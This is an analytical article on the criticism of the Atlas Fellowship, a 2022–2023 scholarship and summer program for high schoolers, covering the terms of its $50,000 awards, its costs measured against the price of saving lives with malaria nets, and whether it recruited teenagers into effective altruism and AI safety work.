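# Criticism of the Atlas Fellowship and the organizers' responses

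## What was the Atlas Fellowship, and was its money unrestricted?

The Atlas Fellowship was a scholarship and summer program for high school students that ran in 2022 and 2023 from Berkeley, California. In its first year, it took applications from all over the world and promised each winner $50,000 and a free 11-day stay with other winners. The award fell to $10,000 in the second year, and in November 2023 the organizers announced that they would run no more programs.

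Atlas's money and many of its critics came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with given resources. EA overlaps with the rationalist community, a network that studies how to reason and decide better and is centered on the website LessWrong, where the founders advertised Atlas. Most of the criticism appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site. People there routinely ask what a sum of money would have achieved elsewhere, and a $50,000 check for a teenager was an obvious case to ask about. But answering that question first required settling a more basic disagreement about whether the money was unrestricted.

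### Founders and funders

Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx founded Atlas. Vollmer, who posts on the EA Forum as Jonas V, previously ran EA Funds, which makes grants within the movement, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Atlas's tax return for 2023 lists as a president of the organization, announced the program in a tweet on March 29, 2022, shortly before the formal launch. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the announcement in *For high schoolers* (2022). Aschenbrenner listed the $50,000 first among the program's attractions, ahead of the summer program. The launch notice, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, appeared on LessWrong on April 3. In it, the founders offered about 100 places, open to anyone in high school or aged 14 to 19, and named two funders.

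One funder was Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism, now called Coefficient Giving. In March 2022 it recommended $5 million for Atlas through the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central charities. Good Ventures' grant record, *Atlas Fellowship*, gives the purpose as helping talented high school students toward "highly impactful careers" and lists the grant under work to grow the community of people trying to improve the long-run future.

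The other was the FTX Future Fund, which had opened weeks earlier. Blockworks reported in *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* that the fund's money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In a progress report that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) listed $5 million for Atlas among 25 grants and investments that its own staff had found, worth about $73 million in total. It described the scholarships as money for students "to use towards educational opportunities and enrolling in a summer program". The fund ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

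From then on, all the known grants came from Open Philanthropy. It recommended $1.8 million for general support in December 2022, describing Atlas's work as "applied research" into finding talent and awarding scholarships on a large scale. It followed with another $2 million, which Longterm Wiki's *Grant* dates to April 2023. The four grants total $13.8 million.

### Who got in, and what they received

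The founders wrote that they chose high school students because many of the world's problems lack talented people to work on them, while "much of the world's talent is stuck in high school". These students were taking up rowing to get into Harvard, or otherwise putting great effort into displaying their academic ability. The founders wanted to give them a chance to stop worrying about money, deadlines and prestige, and to start on something that mattered.

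An outreach guide from the Atlas Fellowship (2022) describes three application stages: a written round of less than an hour, a second written round of three to five hours, and an interview by invitation. The organizers moved the deadline from April 10 to April 17 and offered $500 to anyone who nominated a student who had not already applied and who then won a place. A LessWrong reader worried that the prize would encourage glowing references for mediocre candidates. The organizers answered that it was meant to spread the word and that nominations did not affect admissions.

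Those who won the full award and a place at the summer program became fellows. In 2022 Atlas ran five 11-day sessions, four in Berkeley and one in the United Kingdom, each with 8 to 31 students, according to the tax return reproduced in Cause IQ's *Atlas Fellowship*. The Berkeley venue was next to the University of California campus. Topics included Bayes' theorem (a rule for revising a belief when new evidence comes in), the prospects of large language models, and what China's history might teach about ending poverty.

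The standard award was $50,000, but a separate track for India offered about 20 fellows $12,000 each. Finalists, the applicants who narrowly missed selection, each received $1,000 and five free books. Atlas planned for 500 finalists. Fellows could also get help with college applications and apply to a $1 million fund for their own projects.

Sources give different numbers of fellows for 2022. The program's website, in the version that carries the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), gives 111 fellows from 18 countries, while the tax return gives 106 students. The 2023 return, as reproduced by Intellispect, a site that republishes nonprofit filings, lists awards to 99 fellows that year but only 88 students at the sessions. A similar gap between winning and attending could explain the 2022 figures, although the website also links its 111 to the sessions. Vollmer's later online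 prediction market, *Will ≥20 Atlas Fellows be actively working on ambitious projects*, put the total for both years at approximately 230. Subtracting the 99 leaves about 130 for 2022, which matches neither number. Any per-fellow figure is therefore uncertain by at least several percent.

### "No strings attached"

In 2022 a contributor to the EA Forum warned that the movement's sudden wealth was attracting the wrong people, writing that there was easy money to be had and "the vultures are coming". The writer had come across people recommending EA grants because applicants only had to pretend to care about a cause, and had heard of chat servers devoted to gaming the admissions process. The writer's example was Atlas, which offered a "50k, no strings attached scholarship". The writer argued that this was more than most adults earn in a year, and that a prize of that size would tempt people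 to set aside any hesitation about cheating.

Behind the warning is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A funder looks for signs of sincere interest. The larger the reward, the more applicants will produce the signs without the interest, and even good interviewers will then let more of them through. (The related complaint, that a prize like this pressed honest teenagers to adopt their sponsors' beliefs, is a different one.)

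The post was weak evidence. When readers asked how common the behavior was, the writer conceded that the case rested on "hearsay, anecdotes, and people that I've talked to" and that such gaming was not yet common. The post was a forecast about incentives, and the writer, who liked risky grants, did not want Atlas or anyone else to become more cautious. The writer argued against stricter funding, tests of loyalty to EA ideas and giving less to young people.

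How well the forecast applied to Atlas depends partly on what the selectors were testing. Some of it would have been hard to fake. In one sample question on the website, Aisha is analyzing Brett's genes, Brett is analyzing Carmen's, and Carmen is analyzing Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius lack it, and nobody knows about Carmen. Is anyone who has the gene analyzing someone who lacks it? The answer is yes. If Carmen has it, she is analyzing Darius, who doesn't; if she lacks it, Brett is analyzing her. Professing enthusiasm wouldn't help an applicant answer this. But Atlas also looked for "an affinity for truth", curiosity and a habit of starting one's own projects. It had to judge these partly from written answers and conversation, where a determined applicant could fake them more easily.

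One of Atlas's three co-founders replied that they had just seen the post, were busy running a workshop, and might respond properly in a few days. For the time being, they made one correction, that the $50,000 was "for educational purposes only", and asked anyone who had seen Atlas say otherwise to get in touch. Readers responded by quoting Atlas's own list of frequently asked questions. The exchange beneath the comment contains no fuller response from the co-founder, and neither it nor the comment identifies which of the three was writing.

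### What the FAQ allowed

According to the FAQ, fellows should treat the award as "professional development funding". Examples included college tuition, textbooks, technology, professional travel and support during an unpaid internship. Atlas placed the after-tax money in a trust fund that its team managed, and promised fellows continuing guidance on spending it well. At 18, fellows chose between two ways to withdraw the money.

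The first was a yearly request, in which the fellow told Atlas how much they wanted and for what, and Atlas considered the uses case by case. The FAQ recommended this route as a way to avoid scholarship displacement, which happens when a college cuts its own financial aid because a student has outside money. It also gave Atlas some control over how the money was used, but only until the fellow finished an undergraduate degree. Atlas would then send whatever was left, and the FAQ set no separate test for that remainder. On a plain reading, a fellow who asked for nothing during college would receive the entire balance after graduating.

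The second route was a single payment of the whole sum directly to the student, with no request to approve. The passages that readers quoted don't mention receipts, reports or a duty to repay anything. A separate agreement with each fellow could have added such requirements, but nobody in the exchange, including the co-founder, pointed to one. The FAQ offered the choice at 18, so a 14-year-old winner had to wait four years, while someone who won at 18 or 19 was already old enough.

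Readers drew different conclusions from this. One thought "no strings attached" was not quite right but was closer than "educational purposes only". Another reasoned that someone willing to deceive the selectors was unlikely to obey an instruction about spending. A third had been alarmed to hear of the award, which was more than their household earned in a year, but calmed down when they understood that it could only go toward college fees. The FAQ now left them unsure, since an unrestricted award and one limited to college fees were "two radically different products". In a separate EA Forum discussion, a critic used the phrase "no strings attached", a more sympathetic reader replied by quoting the same FAQ text, and the critic accepted the correction.

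The co-founder's description is the less accurate of the two. Travel for work and support during an internship are not education in the ordinary sense, and by paying a lump sum Atlas gave up its obvious means of checking how the money was spent. "No strings attached" is also wrong as a general description, because it overlooks the stated purpose, the wait until 18 and the approval required for yearly requests. But it is nearly right about what an unscrupulous 18-year-old could get out of the award, which was the concern in the original post. Neither side used the accurate description, which is roughly that the money was meant for career development and recipients were trusted to spend it that way after they turned 18.

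The records of how fellows used their grants reflect better on Atlas than the terms do. Intellispect's figures show that Atlas still owed $3.15 million in grants at the end of 2023. It had booked only about $1 million of new grants that year, so at least $2.1 million of the debt must date from 2022. That is around two-fifths of the roughly $5 million that Atlas had set out to award to its first fellows. Some of those fellows were still minors and had no choice in the matter, but there was plainly no general rush to empty the trust. Payments continued after the programs had stopped. The 2024 return, as given in Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, records $688,100 paid to earlier winners who had sent in requests, for "approved academic or professional development expenses", so fellows did use the request procedure. Neither return shows how many had taken the lump sum instead.

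Fellows who joined a later EA Forum discussion, in early 2023, described the money in much the same way. One had the impression that most of the group had barely touched it. That fellow said some had paid for a first semester of college, and that there was no reason to look for ways to spend the award because it did not expire. Another, who had since worked as a junior counselor at the summer sessions, said the attraction was that the money did not have to go on tuition and could pay for research, small projects, tutors or travel to conferences. These fellows liked the program and chose to comment, and one who had spent the money on a personal purchase such as a car would have had little reason to join in. But their understanding of the rules agrees with the FAQ.

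The Atlas Fellowship website later specified that the smaller 2023 award was for "education and professional development-related expenses", and gave tuition, tutoring, project equipment and conference travel as examples. This wording was close to that of the first-year FAQ and much broader than the co-founder's correction.

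## Was $50,000 per student a good use of money?

On February 24, 2023, a pseudonymous EA Forum user asked why 100 high school students needed $50,000 each. The poster had applied to Atlas without success, was friends with many fellows, and had attended SPARC. SPARC and ESPR are older, free summer programs in reasoning for talented teenagers. Both had been running for close to a decade and, without offering $50,000, had attracted many students who went on to universities such as MIT and Oxford.

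The poster added up the prizes that Atlas had advertised for its first year, which were the standard awards, the Indian awards, the finalists' awards and the fund for fellows' projects:

(100 × $50,000) + (20 × $12,000) + (500 × $1,000) + $1,000,000 = $6,740,000

That is about $56,000 for each of 120 fellows. The poster estimated $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow with instructors, venue and travel, but didn't show the calculation. The estimate may have come from dividing the two $5 million grants that launched Atlas by 120, which gives $83,000. The poster wrote that this money would save over 20 lives if given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The poster also thought Atlas was overpaying, because an award of $25,000 might attract 80% to 90% of the same applicants, and an unconditional $5,000 might attract just as many good ones.

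Neither Atlas nor Open Philanthropy answered the questions about cost in that discussion. Fellows and onlookers defended the program instead, mostly without inside figures.

### The price in lives

Effective altruists usually use estimates of the cost of saving a life from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell (2021) estimated a cost of about $4,500 for the mosquito nets it had funded in 2020, and used a distribution in Guinea to explain the figure. There, $4,500 buys about 1,000 nets, of which people use roughly 795. Those protect 1,431 people, about 12 of whom would normally die each year from all causes. The nets prevent about 0.6 of those deaths a year for 2.1 years, or 1.3 deaths in total. GiveWell lowers that to one because other funders respond to the donation by moving some of their own money away from nets.

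At $4,500 a life, $80,000 to $90,000 saves 18 to 20 people, slightly fewer than the poster claimed. But GiveWell put the 2021 average for the same charity at $5,500, which lowers the range to 15 or 16. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in October 2026, also gives $5,500 as the average for 2022 to 2024. A large extra donation saves fewer lives per dollar than these averages suggest, because the best opportunities get money first. In late 2023, GiveWell estimated that the last grant it made to life-saving programs of all kinds saved a life for around $7,500. At that price, the money for one fellow saves 11 or 12 people. The poster's figure of 20 was too high, perhaps by nearly half, but the money could still have saved a good number of lives.

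A more basic objection is that nobody was going to spend this money on nets. Open Philanthropy paid for Atlas from its budget for reducing global catastrophic risks, and would otherwise probably have funded something else in that field. But it also funded nets, on GiveWell's advice, so it could have moved the money to nets. Even if it never would have, the comparison is useful because it shows how much good Atlas had to do to justify its cost.

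The fellow who had since worked as a junior counselor accepted the comparison on those terms. They believed that the first group would save more than 2,000 lives, about as many as $10 million would save through nets. They based much of their case on AI safety. They estimated that fewer than 500 people worked full time on making AI systems do what people intend, and Atlas had shown the arguments for that work to perhaps 60 students heading for technical degrees. If a handful of those students joined so small a field, they would noticeably enlarge it. The fellow admitted having no hard evidence and called the estimate of lives saved "frankly anecdotal".

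### Betting on a few exceptional people

Several replies relied on the idea of hits-based giving, funding many projects that are likely to fail in the hope that a few succeed enough to make up for the rest. One commenter suggested that Atlas might reasonably prefer one student in the 99th percentile of potential impact to ten in the 95th. If so, an extra $45,000 to attract that student would be well spent, even if it sounded excessive. Another thought the idea was worth testing if the founders and funders expected $500 million worth of impact.

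The argument is sound up to a point, but it depends on a few fellows achieving a great deal. If one fellow in a hundred does nearly all the good, that person has to do as much good with $10 million of funding as saving about 1,800 lives at $5,500 each. It also has to be good that wouldn't have happened without Atlas, which is a hard condition to meet because a teenager with so much promise is likely to do well anyway. SPARC or a good university might have found the same person.

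One commenter doubted that the money changed much, because a promising young person with a good project could already get funding from within effective altruism. Others answered that the Long-Term Future Fund, the obvious place to apply, was slow and wanted a specific plan. A researcher who eventually won a grant from it said that at an earlier stage they would have written "a very awkward ask". They had sold corporate software and taught math to pay for their early work, and thought $50,000 would have given them much more freedom.

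They also pointed to the Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 and has some famous alumni. Commenters questioned the comparison because the Thiel Fellowship was well established and took people who were ready to start something, whereas Atlas was new and took younger students. One also asked why, if the aim was freedom, Atlas required recipients to spend the money on academic expenses. The researcher conceded this was a fair point.

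### Would a smaller award have attracted the same students?

Nobody in the discussion knew whether $50,000 per student was a good use of money, because Atlas had tried only one award size outside its Indian track. To learn how award size affects applications, a program has to offer different amounts to otherwise similar students and compare who applies. The $12,000 awards on the Indian track can't serve as that comparison, because the money goes much further in India and students there have different alternatives.

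Even a count of applications would not be enough to judge whether $50,000 per student was a good use of money. The only available figure comes from Lumiere Education, a private education company, which reported over 7,000 applicants for 128 places in 2022. With more than 50 applicants per place, Atlas could have lost most of them without harm, as long as the best still applied. Testing that would require measuring the quality of applicants as well as their number.

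Both sides argued by comparison with other programs. Asked for evidence, the poster cited Non-Trivial, which offered scholarships of about $500, and Emergent Ventures, which attracted exceptional people with grants in the thousands. A critic of the post replied that nobody had shown whom the $500 scholarships attracted, and that most Emergent Ventures grants were closer to $10,000. The critic also listed several fellowships with awards comparable to Atlas's, but these show only what other funders chose to pay. Although the critic was defending Atlas, they would have preferred an award of $10,000 to $30,000.

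Halving the standard award would have saved $2.5 million across 100 fellows. If, as the poster guessed, it had also put off 10% to 20% of them, Atlas was paying roughly $125,000 to $250,000 for each fellow it would otherwise have lost, enough to save 23 to 45 lives at $5,500 each. Atlas would have filled those places with the next-best applicants, so the extra money bought only the difference between those fellows and their replacements. That difference could be enormous for some students. But a defender of the full award has to believe that the students most sensitive to money were also far better than the applicants who would have replaced them, and nobody offered evidence of that.

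The poster had heard from friends that many fellows had parents who could already pay for college. Two commenters replied that this justified a larger award, because a given sum is less tempting to someone with plenty of money. They were right about incentives, but their argument undermines the other main defense of paying those students, which is that the money would help them do things they couldn't otherwise afford. The less a student needs $50,000, the more Atlas must pay to attract them and the less good the payment does afterward. An interesting program and good company might have attracted such students for less money.

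### Did the fellows need the money?

The best information on this came from Vollmer, who had polled fellows on whether they would benefit from a scholarship covering all their college costs. One fellow reported the results on the forum. Of 50 to 60 respondents, 7 said their parents were already paying for everything and 9 already had a full scholarship. Another 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or let them borrow less. In answer to a separate question, 23 said they could attend a better college if money were no concern.

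The poster objected to the wording because anyone who saw even a small chance that the poll would lead to a full scholarship had a reason to say yes. The fellow doubted that people would lie for that, but agreed that those who couldn't afford college were more likely to respond. Among the fellows they had talked to about it, they counted 12 who could not easily afford college and 5 who could. That is a small sample of one person's friends, but it is consistent with the poll.

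The results partly support both sides. At least 16 respondents, more than a quarter, already had their college costs covered, which is consistent with what the poster's friends said, but a clear majority did not. However, the poll asked about a full scholarship, which at an expensive American university is worth several times the Atlas award. One fellow expected to need about $150,000 in loans even with the Atlas money. For a student in that position, $50,000 would reduce their debt but might not change where they study.

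Fellows made a better case for what the money could do outside college. One, whose family could pay full tuition, was considering a year abroad at a company whose work they admired, possibly without pay, and didn't think their parents would have funded it. Others talked about taking gap years, working on a project for a few months without worrying about rent, or not having to take a corporate job to repay loans. Ordinary scholarships rarely pay for such things. But these were mostly plans. According to Impala's figures, Atlas still owed recipients $1.64 million at the end of 2024. Even after allowing for the 2023 awards, roughly $650,000 or more of that must have dated from 2022. Having this money available may still have given students confidence, but after two years they hadn't yet used it for a gap year or anything else.

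### What Atlas spent

Readers can check the poster's estimate of $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow against Atlas's Form 990s, its yearly public tax returns. There are two versions of the 2022 accounts, and they differ by more than a factor of two.

| Year | Total expenses | Awards and other grants | Students at the programs | Expenses per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, original return | $3,532,150 | not listed separately | 106 | $33,300 |
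| 2022, revised figures | $8,111,829 | $6,106,500 | 106 | $76,500 |
| 2023 | $4,456,125 | $1,021,425 | 88 | $50,600 |
| 2024 | $827,375 | $10,000 | none | none |

The original total for 2022 comes from Cause IQ and the revised one from Impala. Impala dates the revised figures to 2023, but they must describe 2022, because their closing balance exactly matches the opening balance implied by the 2023 return. The two totals differ by $4.58 million, and Atlas owed $4.56 million in unpaid awards at the end of 2022, so the original return evidently left out most of the money that Atlas had promised but not yet paid. According to a note in the 2024 return, reproduced by Impala, Atlas recorded awards in its earlier returns when it made them, at their present value (slightly less than face value, because payment comes later).

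The revised figure is the better guide to the first year's cost. The poster's estimate of $76,500 per student was a little high. Using Lumiere's figure of 128 fellows instead of the 106 students who attended lowers it to about $63,000. At $5,500 per life saved, spending either amount on mosquito nets would save 12 to 14 people.

In April 2023, two months after the post, the organizers cut the award to $10,000. That year's version of *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* announced the cut without giving a reason. The post may have played a part, but the collapse of FTX had already removed one of Atlas's two funders. Open Philanthropy was still willing to fund Atlas, as Good Ventures dates its last grant to that same month.

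In 2023, after reducing its award, Atlas still spent $50,600 for each of the 88 students who attended, about as much as the old award alone. Subtracting the $363,915 it earned from renting out space brings the figure to $46,500. According to Intellispect's copy of the tax return, the largest expense was occupancy (rent and other building costs), at $1.13 million, or $12,800 per student. Scholarships and other awards to recipients in the US and abroad came to $994,000, and staff to $734,000. Atlas spent $233,000 on lawyers and accountants and $183,000 on travel. About $867,000 falls outside the categories that Intellispect lists.

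These sums don't give a precise cost per student. The awards went to 99 fellows and 134 finalists, not just to the 88 who came to Berkeley. Atlas also advised students on college applications, supported earlier fellows and made small grants to other organizations. The three programs took up about a month in total, but Atlas paid for its building for much longer and rented some of it out. In 2024, when it had no students, Atlas still spent $604,359 on offices, occupancy and IT, almost three-quarters of its total spending. Some of that arguably belongs in the cost of the earlier programs, which would make them more expensive than they look.

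Leaving out awards and grants, Atlas spent about $19,000 per attending student in 2022 and $39,000 in 2023. Part of the rise may be an accounting effect, because the first Open Philanthropy grant went through the Centre for Effective Altruism and some early expenses may not appear in Atlas's own accounts. The poster and most of those who replied had focused on the size of the award, but by 2023 the award was the smaller part of the cost. An 80% cut in the award reduced total spending per student by only about a third.

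Atlas spent $13.4 million over all three years, or about $58,000 for each of its roughly 230 fellows. At $5,500 per life saved, the same money would have saved about 2,400 people.

### What the organizers concluded

Atlas surveyed its first fellows anonymously right after the program and again several months later, and more than 80% answered. According to the 2023 announcement, they rated the program 9 out of 10 both times. The typical fellow said they used techniques such as looking for the crux of a disagreement more often than before the program, about once a week instead of once a month. The announcement's writer had the impression that the experience had been "fairly transformative" for about 30% of fellows. If so, that is some 33 people, at a cost of roughly $245,000 each. This evidence is all about the summer program, so it doesn't show that the $50,000 added anything. Students at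 SPARC or ESPR might have given equally good ratings.

Defenders had asked for patience. One commenter wanted to let the project "breathe a few years", and the former junior counselor thought a fair verdict would take 5 to 10 years, though possibly less. A 17-year-old's career could reasonably take that long to show results. But Open Philanthropy couldn't wait that long to decide on the next grant, and waiting alone wouldn't show what Atlas caused. That would require comparing fellows with similar students who weren't selected. Atlas's finalists were an unusually good comparison group because they had almost won.

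In a letter on the Atlas Fellowship website in November 2023, Vollmer announced that there would be no more programs and gave three reasons. Vollmer had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, and funders were now unlikely to pay for that. Rapid progress in AI had also persuaded Vollmer and other staff that they could do more good by working on AI safety. Finally, Vollmer wrote that Atlas had helped talented young people take on ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". The letter survives in a copy of the site, and a notice on the EA Forum at the time linked to the original and listed the same reasons.

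Vollmer, who had the most reason to defend the program, said he made this concession after a thorough evaluation. The letter gives no figures from that evaluation and doesn't discuss whether the first awards were too large. He could have been disappointed by good results if he had hoped for extraordinary ones.

Vollmer later set a more specific standard with the prediction market *Will ≥20 Atlas Fellows be actively working on ambitious projects*. Twenty is just under 9% of all fellows, a modest share, though hits-based giving requires only a few successes. Vollmer's examples of work that would count included two studies of the inner workings of language models. Atlas's website also quotes a fellow who had helped draft a proposal for an international agency to verify AI systems, as part of a report for the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction. This is impressive work for people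 barely out of school, but Atlas picked the examples, and it had chosen its fellows partly because they already started ambitious projects on their own.

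## Was Atlas recruiting teenagers into a movement?

The former junior counselor defended the cost of Atlas partly by arguing that some fellows would go on to work on AI safety. That defense raises the question of whether Atlas was recruiting teenagers for a cause. Some critics also thought that large awards pressed applicants to profess beliefs they might not hold, and others worried that intensive programs shape young people who are not well placed to resist. These charges need separate evidence, because a program can recruit openly without punishing disagreement and can strongly influence a 15-year-old without promoting a cause.

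### What the funders were paying for

Recruitment in itself bothered few people on the EA Forum. In the discussion *Why do 100 high-schoolers need $50k each* (2023), one commenter summed up the case for such programs as "talent arbitrage". An 18-year-old earns very little but may earn a six-figure salary five years later. If a person's potential to do good grows in the same way, and a program can change which problem they work on, $50,000 is a cheap way to influence a whole career.

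The commenter, who was not necessarily giving their own opinion, then listed several objections: careers are hard to influence, the privileged students Atlas selected were unlikely to share the values of effective altruism, and the values Atlas taught might do no good or could even cause harm. Another critic suspected that teenagers drift away from EA more often than adults do. All of these except the point about harmful values are complaints that recruitment would fail.

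The better evidence for the charge comes from the funders. Good Ventures lists the first grant under work on the long-run future, while Open Philanthropy's site gives the aim as growing the community working to reduce global catastrophic risks. For the December 2022 grant, Good Ventures gives the focus area as "growing and empowering the EA community", while Open Philanthropy gives it as growing and empowering the community focused on reducing catastrophic risks. The funder probably renamed this area of its work and updated only one of the sites. Under either name, the purpose was to increase the number of people working on a particular set of problems. Longterm Wiki reproduces the record of the third grant, from April 2023, which is labeled "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

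These labels show why Open Philanthropy funded Atlas but reveal little about how Atlas taught. Open Philanthropy used the same budget to fund a summer camp for debaters in high school and their first year of college. According to Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Fellowship*, it gave the camp about $322,000 in July 2022 and stated that the camp would focus on concepts related to effective altruism. So it was willing to fund openly EA-themed teaching at this age and to describe it that way. Its descriptions of Atlas's program mention no such theme.

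### The organizers' account

The April 2023 announcement of the smaller award also addressed recruitment, in points its writer felt "compelled to add" though they should have gone without saying. According to the announcement, Atlas selected applicants for rationality, intelligence and agency, "rather than things like value alignment" (agreement with the movement's values). It designed the program to develop fellows intellectually and as entrepreneurs, not to change their career plans. It chose instructors it trusted to help fellows clarify and pursue their own values without trying to change those values.

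Open Philanthropy was paying to enlarge a community, but Atlas could have done that without pushing students to join it. Suppose Atlas picks 100 able students without asking what they care about, and presents the arguments about AI risk fairly alongside other subjects. If five find the arguments convincing and later take up the work, a field of fewer than 500 people has grown by more than 1%. A funder confident in its arguments might prefer this approach, because people who reach a conclusion on their own are more likely to stick with it.

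Even if no assessor ever considers an applicant's values, selecting for a way of thinking selects to some extent for its usual conclusions. Atlas advertised on LessWrong and looked for people who enjoyed its style of reasoning, and such people are more likely than other bright teenagers to find that community's arguments persuasive. The choice of subjects also matters, because a student who spends 11 days among people who take AI risk seriously will probably consider a career working on it more readily than one in, say, cancer research.

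The statement about careers is harder to reconcile with the rest. Atlas Fellowship offered its 2023 fellows internships suited to their skills and mentors who would help them find "ambitious, impactful work." The announcement also gave faster learning about AI safety as an example of how the first program had transformed some fellows. This doesn't contradict the statement, since Atlas could welcome a result without designing the program to produce it, but it shows that Atlas counted movement toward its funder's field as a success.

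How much a family could learn about this depended on which page they read. Atlas's list of frequently asked questions described the program as inspired by rationality and effective altruism, and its community as an experiment in going beyond them. It also said that Atlas's staff were interested in problems such as AI, future pandemics and geopolitical instability. The announcement on LessWrong quoted the passage at length and told readers where to find the full version, which was second from the bottom of the list. The surviving copy of the website's main page doesn't contain the words "effective altruism". It names Open Philanthropy but describes it only as "a large philanthropic organization in the US". A parent who read only this page would have learned that the program covered AI and existential risk, but not that its funder wanted more people to work on them.

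The entry on Atlas in the movement's own wiki, on the EA Forum, also changed. It had said that Atlas aimed to help students "pursue high-impact careers", but an editor rewrote it to say that Atlas aimed to help them through thinking tools, a scholarship and support for their projects. Forum users write these entries, so the edit doesn't show that Atlas changed its policy, though the older wording is close to the funder's account of Atlas and the newer wording is close to the organizers' account.

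### What Atlas taught

According to the April 2023 announcement, the core classes covered epistemic rationality (how to form accurate beliefs), markets, agency, mathematical modeling and integrity. The electives included machine learning, the risks of artificial general intelligence, game theory, ending poverty, climate change and math puzzles. Fellows practiced Fermi estimates, rough calculations of unknown quantities from a few reasonable guesses, and studied "big history", which treats the whole past from the Big Bang onward as one story.

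Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Program*, a directory entry, adds a sample day. It is a weak source because it gives 2026 dates for a program that closed in 2023, but the description seems to come from Atlas's own material. The day included a morning "rant" about paradoxes in thermodynamics, a session on machine learning, foam swords, and a challenge to build a working food delivery startup. AI risk was again one elective among several. On this evidence, about half the timetable could have come from an imaginative math camp, and most of the rest was the rationalist community's standard curriculum.

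The staff also wanted fellows to get used to betting on their beliefs. Manifold, the company behind an online prediction market, described a camp currency called clips in its planning notes for 2022, *Ross Atlas Fellowship*. Fellows would earn clips by solving puzzles and turning up for daily challenges, and would bet with them because the rules prohibited betting with dollars. On the third day, an instructor would explain prediction markets, in which people trade on what they think will happen. Fellows could then practice on questions such as whether dinner would arrive on time. If the camp followed these plans, it taught a distinctive culture, but one that rewards a student for being right when the instructor is wrong. Such bets have to be settled within days, though, so no fellow could win clips by doubting that AI would cause a catastrophe in 20 years.

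AI took up more of the program in 2023, when Atlas announced a "special focus" on it for the year. Atlas had already raised the subject in its first-year application, which asked applicants to analyze an essay on AI risk, according to the former junior counselor. The counselor thought this was a benefit of the $50,000 award, which gave applicants a strong reason to understand the argument and build a "thoughtful counterargument". Many had probably never considered the subject in depth. If the essay came early in the process, it may have reached thousands of teenagers, far more than the hundred or so who won.

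The counselor made the same case for the summer program, arguing that it was worth exposing students to these ideas just before they chose a career. Most of the fellows the counselor had kept up with were still interested in AI risk months later, though the counselor acknowledged that they might not be typical. The account is good evidence that the program interested some fellows in AI risk, as the funder had hoped. It doesn't show how many would have become interested anyway, and by the end of 2022 AI was in the news everywhere.

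### Did applicants have to agree?

The worry about beliefs first came up in the 2022 discussion of people who might feign an interest in EA for money. One commenter was more concerned about honest students, and feared that anyone who even thought funders would reward certain beliefs might reason less well. The commenter asked readers to imagine impressionable students keeping quiet about their doubts in case someone held these against them later, but knew of no student who had done so. The commenter also noted that Atlas's FAQ did not discuss how Atlas would tell sincere applicants from insincere ones, but accepted that the FAQ was written for applicants, not critics.

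In the February 2023 discussion, a finalist wrote that they hadn't faked anything, but that applicants had to frame their answers to fit the way Atlas's staff thought, and could work out what that was from the website. The finalist compared this with applying to American colleges and believed that students from elite schools were better at it. This is one person's impression, and the finalist didn't see how the staff scored the answers. But they had done well in the process, had been to a rationality camp and wanted Atlas to continue, so the criticism is unlikely to have come from resentment.

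The finalist, though, was complaining about style, and more about unfairness to less privileged students than about ideology. An applicant can learn to state assumptions and put probabilities on claims without coming to believe that AI is dangerous. Another commenter in the same discussion wanted assurance that Atlas did not choose people for their involvement in EA or their fluency in its language. Such fluency is the aspect of style that is hardest to separate from belief, because a teenager who writes in the movement's vocabulary has usually spent time with its ideas. An assessor could easily mistake that familiarity for good reasoning.

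If the counselor remembered the AI essay correctly, it is evidence against the charge, because a student who hid every doubt would have had little to write for a counterargument. The award's terms also reduced the pressure once students had won. The counselor pointed out that the money was available before the program began, so a bored fellow could have ignored the classes. The website quotes a fellow who expected Atlas to have a lasting effect on their "confidence to discuss my opinions openly", though Atlas naturally chose favorable quotations.

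However, fellows might want more from Atlas or its friends after the award. The program had its own fund for fellows' projects, it hired at least one fellow as a counselor within weeks, and other EA funders made grants to young people. The commenter feared that somebody might hold a student's doubts against them "later", and paying the scholarship in advance doesn't remove that risk. Vollmer wrote in early 2023 that the team had been discussing how to get "disagreeable people" to apply and to feel comfortable at Atlas. The remark suggests that he took the problem seriously and that Atlas had not yet solved it.

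### How far can the program shape a teenager?

None of the sources describes Atlas pressuring a fellow into a belief. The broader worry is that a teenager can be persuaded without pressure, by making close friends away from home, meeting impressive adults and hearing that the future of humanity may depend on a few neglected problems. *The road you might want to take*, an EA Forum post about programs for people under 18, calls this danger "passive prescriptivism". Its writer had taken up effective altruism quickly while unsure what to do after school, when a community of people doing something that mattered looked like an obvious choice. The writer wanted such programs to describe worldviews to students without prescribing one. But the post is based on one person's experience, and the programs it names are Leaf and Non-Trivial, not Atlas.

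According to one organizer, staff at the older camps, SPARC and ESPR, kept debating how much explicit exposure to effective altruism (EA) to give students, and had mostly settled on fairly little. An ESPR staff member once hoped to promote an agenda and colleagues objected, though two guest speakers did talk about EA and existential risk.

Atlas had one sensible protection, which was that both the program and every session in it were optional, according to Grantable's entry. The entry lists 4 to 7 hours of activities a day. A fellow could take the scholarship and stay at home, or come to Berkeley and skip the class on AI risk. That is more freedom than most schools allow, but a 16-year-old may not feel very free to miss a class that all their new friends are attending.

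The organizers' survey of the first group is the only systematic evidence from fellows. In it, most fellows were still very satisfied months later, when the excitement of the trip had worn off. Over 80% of the 111 fellows responded. If the rest, at most about 22 people, had all rated the program 5 out of 10, the average would still have been above 8. If most fellows had come to feel that Atlas had manipulated them, the later ratings would probably have been lower.

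But a satisfaction score doesn't measure influence. People who are glad they joined a movement will also rate the experience highly, so one would expect a 9 from either a good educational program or a successful recruiting one. An average can also hide a few people who had a bad time, and they matter most when the worry is about vulnerable teenagers.

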